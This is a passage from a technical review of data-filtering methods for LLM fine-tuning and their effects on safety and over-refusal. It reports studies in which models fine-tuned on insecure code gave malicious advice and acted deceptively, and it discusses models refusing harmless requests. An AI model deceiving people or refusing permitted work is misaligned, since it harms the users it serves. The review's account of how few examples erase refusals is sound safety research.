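In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on predictable task data affects a model's other skills. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, using different versions of the answers. One version used the original answers, another used Llama 3's rephrasings of them, and a third used correct solutions that Llama 3 produced in up to 32 attempts per problem.

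They also tried filtering individual tokens. Before training, the model scores every token in the original answers, and the filter excludes those with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the training loss. In "Add the eggs slowly", this would exclude "Add" and "eggs". The filter removed roughly 20% to 24% of tokens.

| Answers used to train Llama 3 | Average perplexity | Change in accuracy on other tasks (%) | Change in accuracy on MBPP (%) | Size of weight change |
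|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.83 | −34.7 | −2.2 | 17.75 |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −5.3 | −9.6 | 7.31 |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | +3.1 | +1.6 | 6.53 |
| Original, unlikely tokens left out | – | −0.2 | +3.2 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning on the original answers lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from the original model's 72.6% to 18.5%. When the loss left out the unlikely tokens, accuracy was 75.4%.

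The choice of scoring model also affected the results. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 selected the tokens for the 2-billion-parameter version, the smaller model lost 3.8% on other tasks and 7.3% on MBPP. When the smaller model selected its own tokens, it gained 0.4% on other tasks and stayed level on MBPP. Wu and colleagues suggest that some tokens are easy for the larger model to predict but difficult for the smaller one.

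Perplexity only partly explains these results. Leaving out a random quarter of tokens reduced the small Gemma model's performance drop on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on choosing the unlikely ones. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also had a large effect. When Wu and colleagues left out no tokens but cut the learning rate to a two-hundredth of its usual value, Llama 3's performance on other tasks dropped by only 1.6%, and its MBPP score rose slightly.

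The size of the weight change does not reliably predict the loss on other tasks either. For the small Gemma model, the change was 5.78 with rephrased answers and 5.69 with the original ones, but the model lost 3.2% on other tasks with the rephrased answers and 38.2% with the originals. The direction of the change must also matter.

These experiments mainly measure forgetting, the loss of skills that the fine-tuning data don't cover. Wu and colleagues ran one safety test, using 500 direct harmful requests from AdvBench. The small Gemma model gave harmful responses to 0.96% of them before fine-tuning, 0.58% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76% after training without the unlikely tokens. These differences amount to one or two responses.

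Wu and colleagues conclude that learning to code has little effect on safety, but their test was weak. The ordinarily fine-tuned Gemma model in the safety results had lost only 1.7% on other tasks, compared with 38.2% in the main experiment, so it may have changed too little for damage to appear. Because safety didn't decline, the test also can't show whether the token filter would prevent a decline.

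### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues found that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, remained much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the datasets' original answers. They used 14,624 questions each from Alpaca and Dolly, trained for five epochs, and repeated each condition with five random seeds. They tested the model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and a separate model judged whether each response gave substantial help with the request.

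When fine-tuned on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, though slightly less safe by the end. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written, but an OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca. The important contrast is therefore between the model's own answers and answers written by a person or another model.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. If a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the average gradient over those answers is zero at the start of training:

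$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Individual answers still push the model in various directions, but the pushes tend to cancel out. They don't cancel completely with a finite sample or a different sampling temperature, which could explain some drift over five epochs.

Fraser and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and the two sets of answers may also differ in length, layout and tone, so their result doesn't show that removing high-perplexity answers from ordinary task data would protect safety. A direct test would split Alpaca into examples with high and low response perplexity, match the halves for length and format, and train several models on each. If training on the low-perplexity half weakened refusals less, a perplexity threshold on task data would have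 a safety benefit.

Safety data may need the opposite treatment. Training on a model's own answers tends to preserve its existing behaviour, including its unsafe answers, which fits the large benefit Fang and colleagues saw from revising self-generated safety data. The new refusals were probably less predictable to the model than the answers they replaced, so an upper limit on response perplexity could discard some of the most useful safety examples. Until someone tests this, applying such a limit only to the task data would be sensible.

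## Removing near-duplicates

A deduplication filter compares texts with one another and removes those that repeat something already in the set, whereas a perplexity filter scores each text on its own. Repetition matters because the fine-tuning loss is a sum over examples, so ten copies of an example contribute ten times as much to the gradient as one copy.

### Matching the wording

The simplest method is exact matching. A program converts each text to lower case, strips extra spaces and computes a hash, a number that is always the same for identical texts. It keeps the first text with each hash and drops the rest. This takes one pass through the data, but it misses copies that differ by even a single word.

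Catching near-duplicates requires a graded measure of overlap. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items they contain between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The items are often runs of five consecutive words. "How do I reset the password on my work laptop" contains six such runs. Replacing "work" with "home" leaves four of them intact. The two prompts then have eight distinct runs in total, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Replacing "password" with "passcode" leaves only one, and the similarity falls to 1/11, or 0.09. A small edit to a short prompt can therefore cause a near-duplicate to be missed.

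Comparing every pair is slow, since 100,000 texts form about five billion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons:

1. Apply a hash function to every word run in a text and record the smallest result.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions to get a list of smallest values.
3. Divide the list into *b* bands of *r* values each.
4. Treat two texts as duplicates if all *r* values match in at least one band.

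The smallest hash among all the runs in two texts is equally likely to come from any of them. The two texts have the same smallest value only if it comes from a run they share, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity *s*. All *r* values in a band match with probability $s^r$, and the probability that at least one band matches is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

For *PRIMUS*, the cybersecurity collection, Yu and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, aiming to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. At a similarity of 0.75, one band matches with probability $0.75^8$, or 0.10. The probability of catching the pair is therefore $1 - 0.90^{14}$, or 0.77. The same 112 hashes in 28 bands of 4 would make a much more aggressive filter:

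| Jaccard similarity | Caught with 14 bands of 8 (%) | Caught with 28 bands of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 98 |
| 0.75 | 77 | >99.9 |
| 0.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 |

The 75% target isn't a sharp cut-off. The *PRIMUS* settings miss almost a quarter of pairs at that similarity and remove about a fifth of pairs at 60%. They would have only a 5% chance of matching the two laptop prompts.

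### Matching the meaning

MinHash misses paraphrases that share few sequences of words. Embedding-based removal can catch them by finding each text's nearest neighbours and dropping texts whose cosine similarity to a kept text is above a threshold. Fang and colleagues used this approach on the requests in their safety data, and its effect on harmful responses was too small to distinguish from chance.

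The result of near-duplicate filtering depends on the order of the texts as well as the similarity threshold. Suppose request B has a similarity of 0.88 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.78 to each other. With a threshold of 0.85, a filter that starts with A keeps A and C and drops B. A filter that starts with B keeps only B. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would keep all three.

In fine-tuning data, the choice of which copy to keep also determines which response remains. For example, two nearly identical requests for a phishing email might be paired with different responses, one a refusal and the other a working email. If the filter compares only prompts and keeps the first copy, the model learns from whichever response comes first in the file. Keeping the longer response as a proxy for quality would often favour the phishing email, because refusals tend to be short. A safer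 rule would be to check both responses with a guardrail model before choosing.

Similar prompts can also need opposite responses. A model should help a user who asks "How do I get into my locked car?" but may need to refuse the same question about a neighbour's car. Dropping either example removes a contrast that could help the model learn which requests to refuse. Comparing prompts and responses together would make this mistake less likely.

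### Why one threshold doesn't suit every model

Two texts that are different enough to pass a filter may still teach a model the same thing. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by altering 1,000 educational web texts without changing their meaning, for example by dropping 5% of the words or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. It then compared the gradients of the original and altered versions. A text's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights.

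In smaller models, several kinds of alteration gave a text gradients that were no closer to the original's than those of unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the altered versions' gradients were consistently closer. MinHash would keep both a text and its translation because they share almost no sequences of words, yet a large model may respond to them much as it would to two copies.

Kazdan and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much independent training signal remains. If *n* texts express *K* equally common meanings, the effective number of texts is

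$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here ρ is the share of gradient variation that comes from meaning rather than wording. If 1,000 requests express 100 meanings, they are worth about 500 independent examples when ρ is 0.1, but only about 100 when ρ is 0.9. A similarity threshold based on wording that works for a small model may therefore leave far more redundancy for a large one.

Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web documents and found that the share with a neighbour above any fixed similarity threshold grew as they sampled more documents. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrank predictably up to about 10 million documents, then much faster. In a collection written entirely by language models, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. Most fine-tuning sets are far smaller, but generated safety data can be dense because many requests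 come from the same few instructions. A threshold of 0.85 could remove a much larger share of a big generated pool than of a small one, so it makes sense to recheck pairs near the threshold whenever the pool grows.

These results come from pre-training data. The evidence that redundancy harms a model is less direct. The researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data pools containing exact repeats, because models that small don't reliably recognise when two texts share a meaning. Limited variety raised the loss more in the larger models. None of the experiments measured refusals.

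### Effects on accuracy and memorisation

In its clearest test of deduplication, *PRIMUS* measured cybersecurity knowledge. Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a collection of 1.21 billion tokens, leaving 0.23 billion, and drew a random sample of the same size from the original collection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set for two epochs, and the model trained on the deduplicated set scored significantly higher on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is a fair test of repetition because the sets were the same size, but the experiment used documents for further pre-training, not prompts and responses.

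Other studies measured memorisation, the tendency to reproduce training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. It also cites a study which found that memorisation grows faster than the number of copies. These findings are a good reason to deduplicate data that contain private details, but they don't show whether a model will comply with a new harmful request.

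Measuring duplication seems somewhat useful for predicting task accuracy. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 50 measurements that might predict the result of fine-tuning and kept the 24 most useful, including the share of near-duplicates as estimated by MinHash.

Repetition can also help. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions with a fixed number of weight updates. Training for 128 passes over 400 examples gave accuracy 12 to 26 points higher than training for one pass over 51,200. This was partly because repetition taught the model to finish its answers before the length limit, which it did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32.

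*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) favours fresh examples over extra passes, but it compares them by the loss on unseen examples. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, that loss kept rising while accuracy improved, so the findings may not conflict. However, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports that, on one task, extra passes lowered Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

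Stray duplicates increase the weight of only some examples, unlike extra training passes, which increase the weight of every example equally. Their effect on safety therefore depends on which examples are duplicated.

### Repeated harmful examples and repeated refusals

Removing near-duplicates should weaken the influence of a harmful answer that appears many times in the task data, but it could also weaken a behaviour the developer wants, such as a good refusal that appears many times in the safety data.

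Experiments that varied the number of examples support both expectations. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), harmful-response rates rose as researchers added harmful question-and-answer pairs to the task data. With 1,500 pairs, the rate exceeded 50% for every model and dataset they tried. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions and found that increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,500 lowered its harmfulness score on one test from 26.0 to 12.2.

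Neither experiment tested copies of the same example, which may have less effect than new examples. Training repeatedly on a few examples can still do great damage, as Qi and colleagues found with ten examples and ten epochs. A direct test would compare training on 100 different harmful examples with training on ten repeated ten times, then make the same comparison with refusals.

Such a test would also have to control the mixing ratio. Suppose a set has 9,000 task examples and 1,000 safety examples, and deduplication removes half the safety examples. The mixing ratio falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. Any rise in harmful responses could then come from the smaller share of safety data rather than the loss of repetition. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of safety examples used in training.

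### Repetition in the refusals

Repeated refusals could also cause over-refusal. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the variety of about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with that of 100,000 general responses. The measures included token entropy, the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, and the average share of distinct tokens in segments of 50. Token entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of all tokens that are token *i*, and it is higher when a text uses many tokens about equally often.

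| Responses | Token entropy | Distinct two-token sequences | Different tokens per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 | 0.672 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 | 0.637 |
| Tülu 3, safety subset | 10.05 | 0.103 | 0.659 |
| Tülu 3, general subset | 12.05 | 0.205 | 0.753 |

The safety responses are less varied on every measure, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 9.18 and 0.048 as the values for safety data, but they describe only WildJailbreak. The share of distinct sequences also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, and the researchers matched the number of responses but not their length. The fixed segments avoid this problem and show a gap of only 11–15%. "I'm sorry" appears 5,062 times in the Tülu 3 safety subset, so at most about one response in 20 contains it.

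Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. They measured refusals of harmless requests from XSTest:

| Share of safety data | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 63 | 74 | 79 | 84 | 86 | 81 | 97 |

The trend is mostly upward, but it starts at 63%, and a model trained without safety examples would not normally refuse that many harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models refused at most 28% on the same test, even after training with safety data. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, so it may not be an ordinary refusal rate. They ran three seeds but don't report how much these results varied between them.

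The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not how repetitive it was. More refusals in the training set could cause over-refusal even if each were worded differently. Comparing one stock refusal with many varied ones, while holding the share of safety data at 0.1, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of quantity.

Deduplicating prompts wouldn't remove repeated refusals. A request for a phishing email and a request for help with burglary are very different in meaning, so a filter would keep both, even if each is paired with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Deduplicating responses would remove too much, since it could leave only one example with each stock refusal. Rewriting the refusals to vary their wording would keep the requests, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this can achieve much because refusals have to be direct and unambiguous.

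They instead add a term to the training loss that acts on how the model's internal activations vary. This raised the 1-billion-parameter model's XSTest score from 0.51 to 0.86 (higher is better) and also improved its scores on harmful requests. The explanation is less convincing than the result because, according to the abstract, the term penalises variation concentrated in a few directions, but the published formula rewards it.

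### Removing examples with predictable labels

Safety data can also repeat a pattern without repeating any text. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated examples to train a guardrail model for Southeast Asian languages. In such synthetic data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a classifier could learn that difference instead of learning to recognise harm.

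To remove such shortcuts, the researchers built a simple classifier that considers only which words are present, ignoring their order. The weight of word *v* for label *y* (safe or harmful) is

$$w_v = p(v,y)\,\log\frac{p(v,y)}{p(v)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(v,y)$ is the share of examples that contain word $v$ and have label $y$. Suppose half of all examples are harmful, a word appears in 2% of all examples, and 90% of the examples containing it are harmful. Its weight for the harmful label is then $0.018 \times \log(0.018/0.01)$, or about 0.011. A word that appears equally often in safe and harmful examples would have a weight of zero.

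In each round, the filter removes the 0.2% of examples whose labels this classifier predicts most confidently, then recalculates the weights. It stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the remaining labels are hard to predict from words alone. The filter reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, which corresponds to about 70 rounds.

Tasawong and colleagues call their filter deduplication, but it can remove an example that resembles no other if its words make the label obvious. The guardrail model performed about as well when trained on the smaller set as on the full one. Without a comparison that removes 130,000 examples at random, it's unclear whether removing the predictable ones in particular mattered.

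The method might help with over-refusal in chat models, which can also react to a word such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the request. But it would remove many plainly worded harmful requests from the safety data, and a model still needs to refuse those.

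## Restricting the subject matter

A domain filter compares each example with a description of the subjects the developer wants and removes those that don't match closely enough. It can keep recipes out of medical task data, or keep safety data focused on requests that involve harm. Experiments that hold the subject constant have still found large differences in safety, so filtering by subject does not ensure that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

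### Keywords, embeddings and a cut-off

A domain filter needs a reference set *R* of keywords or sample texts, an embedding model *e* and a cut-off τ. It keeps a text *x* if

$$\max_{r \in R} \cos\big(e(x), e(r)\big) \geq \tau$$

Fang and colleagues compare each request only with the keyword that prompted it, using the embedding model bge-small-en-v1.5 and a cut-off of 0.5. They could therefore discard a request that was generated for "theft" but is about hacking, even though "cybercrime" is also on their list.

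Indirect wording can cause the same kind of loss. One of their requests, generated for the keyword "human trafficking", asks how to travel between two places without detection, but doesn't mention people, borders or exploitation. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for exploitation, travel and secrecy. The keyword might be (3, 1, 1) and the request (0, 3, 2). Their dot product is 5 and the product of their lengths is 11.96, so the similarity is 0.42 and the filter drops the request. A harmless question about the date of a treaty on human trafficking might be (3, 0, 0). Its similarity to the keyword is 0.90, so the filter keeps it.

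Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would keep the travel request but let in more unrelated text. It would be better to add sample requests to the reference set. If the set included "How can someone cross a border unnoticed?", with the embedding (1, 3, 2), the travel request's highest similarity would rise to 0.96. Using the average instead of the highest similarity would remove this benefit. If eight other references each had a similarity of 0.1 to the request, its average similarity to all ten would be only 0.22.

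In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the domain filter had no measurable effect on harmful responses, perhaps because requests generated from a list of keywords are usually closely related to those keywords.

### Broad or narrow safety data

A developer building a medical assistant might restrict its safety data to drugs, self-harm and a few other likely subjects. Split evenly, 717 safety examples would provide about 143 for each of five subjects, or about 19 for each of 38. The narrower set trains the model more on the most likely harms but not at all on the rest, and users don't always keep to the subject the developer had in mind.

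Fang and colleagues adapt a bound on how much safety a model can lose in fine-tuning, which gives a theoretical reason to keep the safety data broad. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the requests in the safety data and those in the original alignment data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same group of requests. If the original data covered 38 subjects equally and the new data covered only five of them, the other 33 would make up about 87% of the original requests and none of the new ones, so the distance would be at least about 0.87. However, the bound only limits the possible damage and its constants are unspecified, so a large distance doesn't prove that safety will suffer.

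The experimental evidence is limited. Fang and colleagues attribute the weakness of public safety datasets partly to limited breadth, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. They used MAUVE to measure how closely three public datasets resemble OLMo 2's original alignment data. MAUVE compares two collections of embedded texts and equals 1 when they match. The requests in Aegis and BeaverTails scored almost the same (0.316 and 0.309), yet OLMo 2's average harmful-response rate was 2.5% with Aegis in the mix and 14.0% with BeaverTails, compared with 0.95% without safety data. The range of requests is unlikely to explain such a gap. The quality of the answers is a more plausible cause, but resemblance to the original answers isn't a good measure of quality. The answers in BeaverTails scored slightly higher than those in Aegis (0.265 against 0.219).

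A proper test would train one model on five subjects and another on 38, with the same number of examples and equally good answers, then measure each model's refusals on both covered and uncovered subjects. Without such a test, broad coverage is a sensible default, but checking the answers probably deserves more effort than adding subjects.

### When alignment data resemble task data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines whether a model loses more safety when its task data resemble its alignment data, the examples first used to train it to refuse. The researchers varied the alignment data and kept the task data the same.

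They trained Llama 2 base models, which had no safety alignment, on 52,000 general conversations plus harmful prompts from BeaverTails paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. To choose among the 7,774 prompts, they embedded each alignment example using the activations of a model without safety training, then averaged its cosine similarity to all the task examples. They built separate models with the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, and measured its harmful-response rate:

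| Model and task data | All alignment examples (%) | Most similar 5,000 (%) | Random 5,000 (%) | Least similar 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 32.3 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 29.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 38.0 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 53.3 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The researchers also tested two Gemma 2 models and a small Qwen 3 model, subsets of 1,000 examples, and two sets of 100 task examples chosen to damage safety. In 35 of the 36 comparisons without added defences, the least similar alignment data gave a lower rate than the most similar.

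The individual gaps are less convincing. The rates move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test requests. At rates near 40%, the difference between two models would then have a standard error of about four points, similar to the gaps for Llama-2-7B. The gaps for Llama-2-13B are mostly larger, but its models also differed before they were trained on any task data. Averaged over the four task sets, the harmful-response rate at that stage was 16.7% with the most similar alignment data and 10.3% with the least similar. Some of the later gap therefore reflects weaker initial alignment rather than faster loss of alignment. Llama-2-7B is a better test because its initial averages were nearly equal, at 7.0% and 6.7%.

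The least similar examples may also have been more varied, since their similarity scores had a wider spread, and variety itself could have made the refusals more durable. However, two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226, which would make any true effect look smaller.

These results give little support for removing alignment examples that resemble the task. Across the five models, the full alignment set gave a lower rate than the 5,000 least similar examples in eight of ten comparisons on Alpaca and SAMSum. Mixing safety data into the task data also had a larger effect than the choice of alignment subset. Adding safety examples amounting to 3% of the Alpaca data lowered the rate for Llama-2-7B with the most similar alignment data from 44.7% to 27.7%. The researchers did not test whether it would help to remove task examples that resemble the alignment data, as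 a domain filter on task data could do.

### The same subject with different answers

Li and colleagues tested task data more directly by changing the answers while keeping the subject the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on four harmless datasets, covering medicine, Python code, science and technology, and Singapore culture. They measured unsafe responses to 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 disguised by attack methods.

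Their reformatting of answers as itemised Markdown, which protected Llama-3 on the medical data, had a similar effect on other models and datasets. Across the medical, coding and science datasets, it lowered the rate on plain questions in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and on disguised questions in all nine. Mistral trained on the science data had the largest drop on plain questions, from 46.7% to 12.2%. The exception was Qwen2 trained on Python code, whose rate on plain questions rose from 3.2% to 5.7%.

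The Singapore dataset, CRAFTSG, already used Markdown, and it left Llama-3 about as safe as before. When the researchers converted its answers to plain text, safety still held. They noticed that thousands of the answers contained phrases such as "as a language model", often in a warning that the information might be out of date. They removed these statements, and in a further version they also told the model to act as a tourist guide:

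| Version of CRAFTSG | Llama-3 (%) | Mistral (%) | Qwen2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Original | 4.1 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain text | 3.1 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| Plain text, AI statements removed | 39.3 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| Plain text, AI statements removed, guide role added | 64.2 | 32.8 | 6.4 |

All four training sets are about Singapore, yet Llama-3's rate on plain harmful questions ranges from 3.1% to 64.2%. The jump from 3.1% to 39.3% is larger than the largest difference Cao and colleagues found between runs that differed only in their seed, which was 26 points. The guide role had less consistent effects, making Llama-3 much less safe but Mistral slightly safer.

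Li and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI statements to "identity calibration", in which restating that the model is a language model reinforces the behaviour it learned in alignment. A simpler explanation is that many of these statements resemble mild refusals. An answer that begins by explaining why the model can't list this month's concerts trains it to decline part of a request, and thousands of such answers might act as weak safety data. Replacing them with answers that state the same limits without mentioning AI would help distinguish between the two explanations.

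### The same examples in nine languages

Translation also keeps the subject constant. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless prompts with responses, modelled on Dolly, and to translate them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models for one epoch on each version, with three seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench. For three of the models, the paper gives these average rates of compliance with the English requests:

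| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | English data (%) | Portuguese data (%) | Hindi data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Qwen's lower rates may not mean better safety, because the model also complied less often with harmless requests and may simply have deteriorated.

The order of the languages can also change with the training settings. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the strength of the LoRA updates, Gemma-3-1B's rate was 44.1% after training on English and 36.8% after training on Portuguese, the reverse of the order in the main experiment. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the differences between Portuguese and Hindi, since native speakers judged only 1% of the sampled translations in each language inaccurate, compared with 17% in Irish.

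The measured effect also depends on the language of the test. Non-English training generally made the larger Gemma-3-4B comply with fewer English requests, but after training on Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. A developer who tested this model only in English would miss that increase. The six models have at most about 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones mostly changed less, so the size of these effects may not carry over to much bigger models.

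### Why a narrow subject is no guarantee

Restricting task data to one subject doesn't confine the changes in a model's behaviour to that subject. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. Such code might let every user of a computer alter a private file. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

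Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so training on code is not enough to produce it. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose didn't show it either, so the context in which the model supplies insecure code matters. A domain filter set to "programming" would keep all three kinds of data. A filter applied only to the responses could separate secure from insecure code, but couldn't separate insecure code the user had requested from insecure code they hadn't.

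Reddy and colleagues also summarise work on why the effects of such narrow training spread. One study found that models trained on different narrow kinds of misconduct develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The researchers argue that general misconduct is a more stable solution than misconduct confined to one subject, and fits the training data with a lower loss. If so, restricting the data to one subject would do little to stop the misconduct from spreading to others.

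This failure differs from the loss of refusals because the model can produce harmful content in reply to a harmless question. A test set of only harmful requests might miss it.

Narrow data can also concentrate the training signal. If *n* examples have gradients of length 1 and an average cosine similarity of *c* between pairs, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$$

For 100 examples, this is 10 when *c* is 0 and 71 when *c* is 0.5. Similar examples can therefore push the model about seven times as far in one direction as unrelated ones. The effect on refusals depends on that direction, which may be why fine-tuning on GSM8K, a very narrow dataset, left refusals mostly intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

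*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* provides some evidence that concentrating the fine-tuning data can make a model less safe. The researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from one cluster. The model's harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 56.3%, and a cluster from Dolly raised it to 68.7%. Examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data did less damage. The researchers did not compare the clusters with 100 random examples, so some of the damage may come from training for five epochs on so small a set.

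These clusters covered a range of subjects. The published examples from Alpaca include tips for staying healthy, features of a good résumé and ways to improve a website. Those from Dolly include separating DJs from singers, sorting comic-book heroes by publisher and naming the oceans. Most of the answers are short lists. A domain filter would split these examples across many subjects and miss what they have in common.

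### Subject, format or response style

A dataset's subject is the weakest predictor of harm, and even the ranking of subjects changes with the model. Among Li and colleagues' original datasets, medical data reduced Llama-3's safety the most on plain harmful questions, while science data had the largest effect on Mistral.

Format has a stronger effect, but its direction varies. Training on itemised answers helped preserve models' safety in Li and colleagues' experiments, while training on short lists undermined Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. The difference may depend on the source of the answers. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reformat the answers, which may have made them closer to what Llama-3 would write itself. This explanation is plausible because a model in Fraser and colleagues' experiment stayed safer after training on its own answers. Reformatting the answers with a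 fixed rule instead of a language model would show how much of the benefit comes from the layout.

Response style, meaning how an answer presents the model and handles the limits of a request, is probably the best predictor of the three. Removing AI statements raised Llama-3's rate by 36 points, while reformatting changed it by at most 11. The evidence is mixed, however. Reformatting had the larger maximum effect on Mistral (34 points, against 14 for removing AI statements), and neither change affected Qwen2 much. Style also can't explain the result of the educational control in the insecure-code experiment, where the purpose of the request made the difference.

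A domain filter on task data could therefore reduce safety by accident. For example, a dataset about Singapore might include a question about this month's concerts, with an answer explaining that a language model can't look them up. A filter that scores responses might drop this example as irrelevant because the answer says little about Singapore. Scoring only the prompts would avoid this, since the question is clearly on the subject.

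## Excluding examples flagged as harmful

Unlike a domain filter, which selects examples by topic, this method uses a classifier to score each example for harmfulness, and the developer drops those that score badly. Such filtering can prevent much of the damage from openly harmful examples in task data, but it is less dependable on safety data, as Fang and colleagues' result with BeaverTails suggests.

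### Scores, thresholds and errors

A guardrail model reads a prompt with its response and gives a raw score *s* to the word "safe" and *u* to the word "unsafe". The probability that the example is safe is

$$v = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{u}}$$

If *s* is 2 and *u* is 0.5, *v* is 0.82. A filter would keep this example at a threshold of 0.5 and drop it at 0.9. A general language model can also grade each example against written criteria, but the developer still needs a cut-off. *GradShield* (2026), for instance, uses a score of 3 for a response that accepts an unsafe role but gives no harmful instructions.

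A false negative is a harmful example that the filter keeps, and a false positive is a harmless one that it drops. Suppose 5% of 10,000 examples are harmful and the filter misses 3% of those. The number left in the training set is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.03 = 15$$

A filter that misses 18% of 500 harmful examples would leave 90 in the training data. Even 15 could matter, since ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiment, although those ten made up the whole training set.

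If the filter also flags 2% of the 9,500 harmless examples, it drops 190 of them along with 485 harmful ones. If only 0.5% of the data were harmful, about four in five dropped examples would be harmless. A stricter threshold catches more harmful examples but also drops more harmless ones, which could disproportionately be about subjects such as medicine or computer security.

The filter also has to score the responses. Safety data consist largely of harmful requests, so a filter that scored only prompts would delete most of the examples, including those with good refusals.

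### Exclusion on harmful task data

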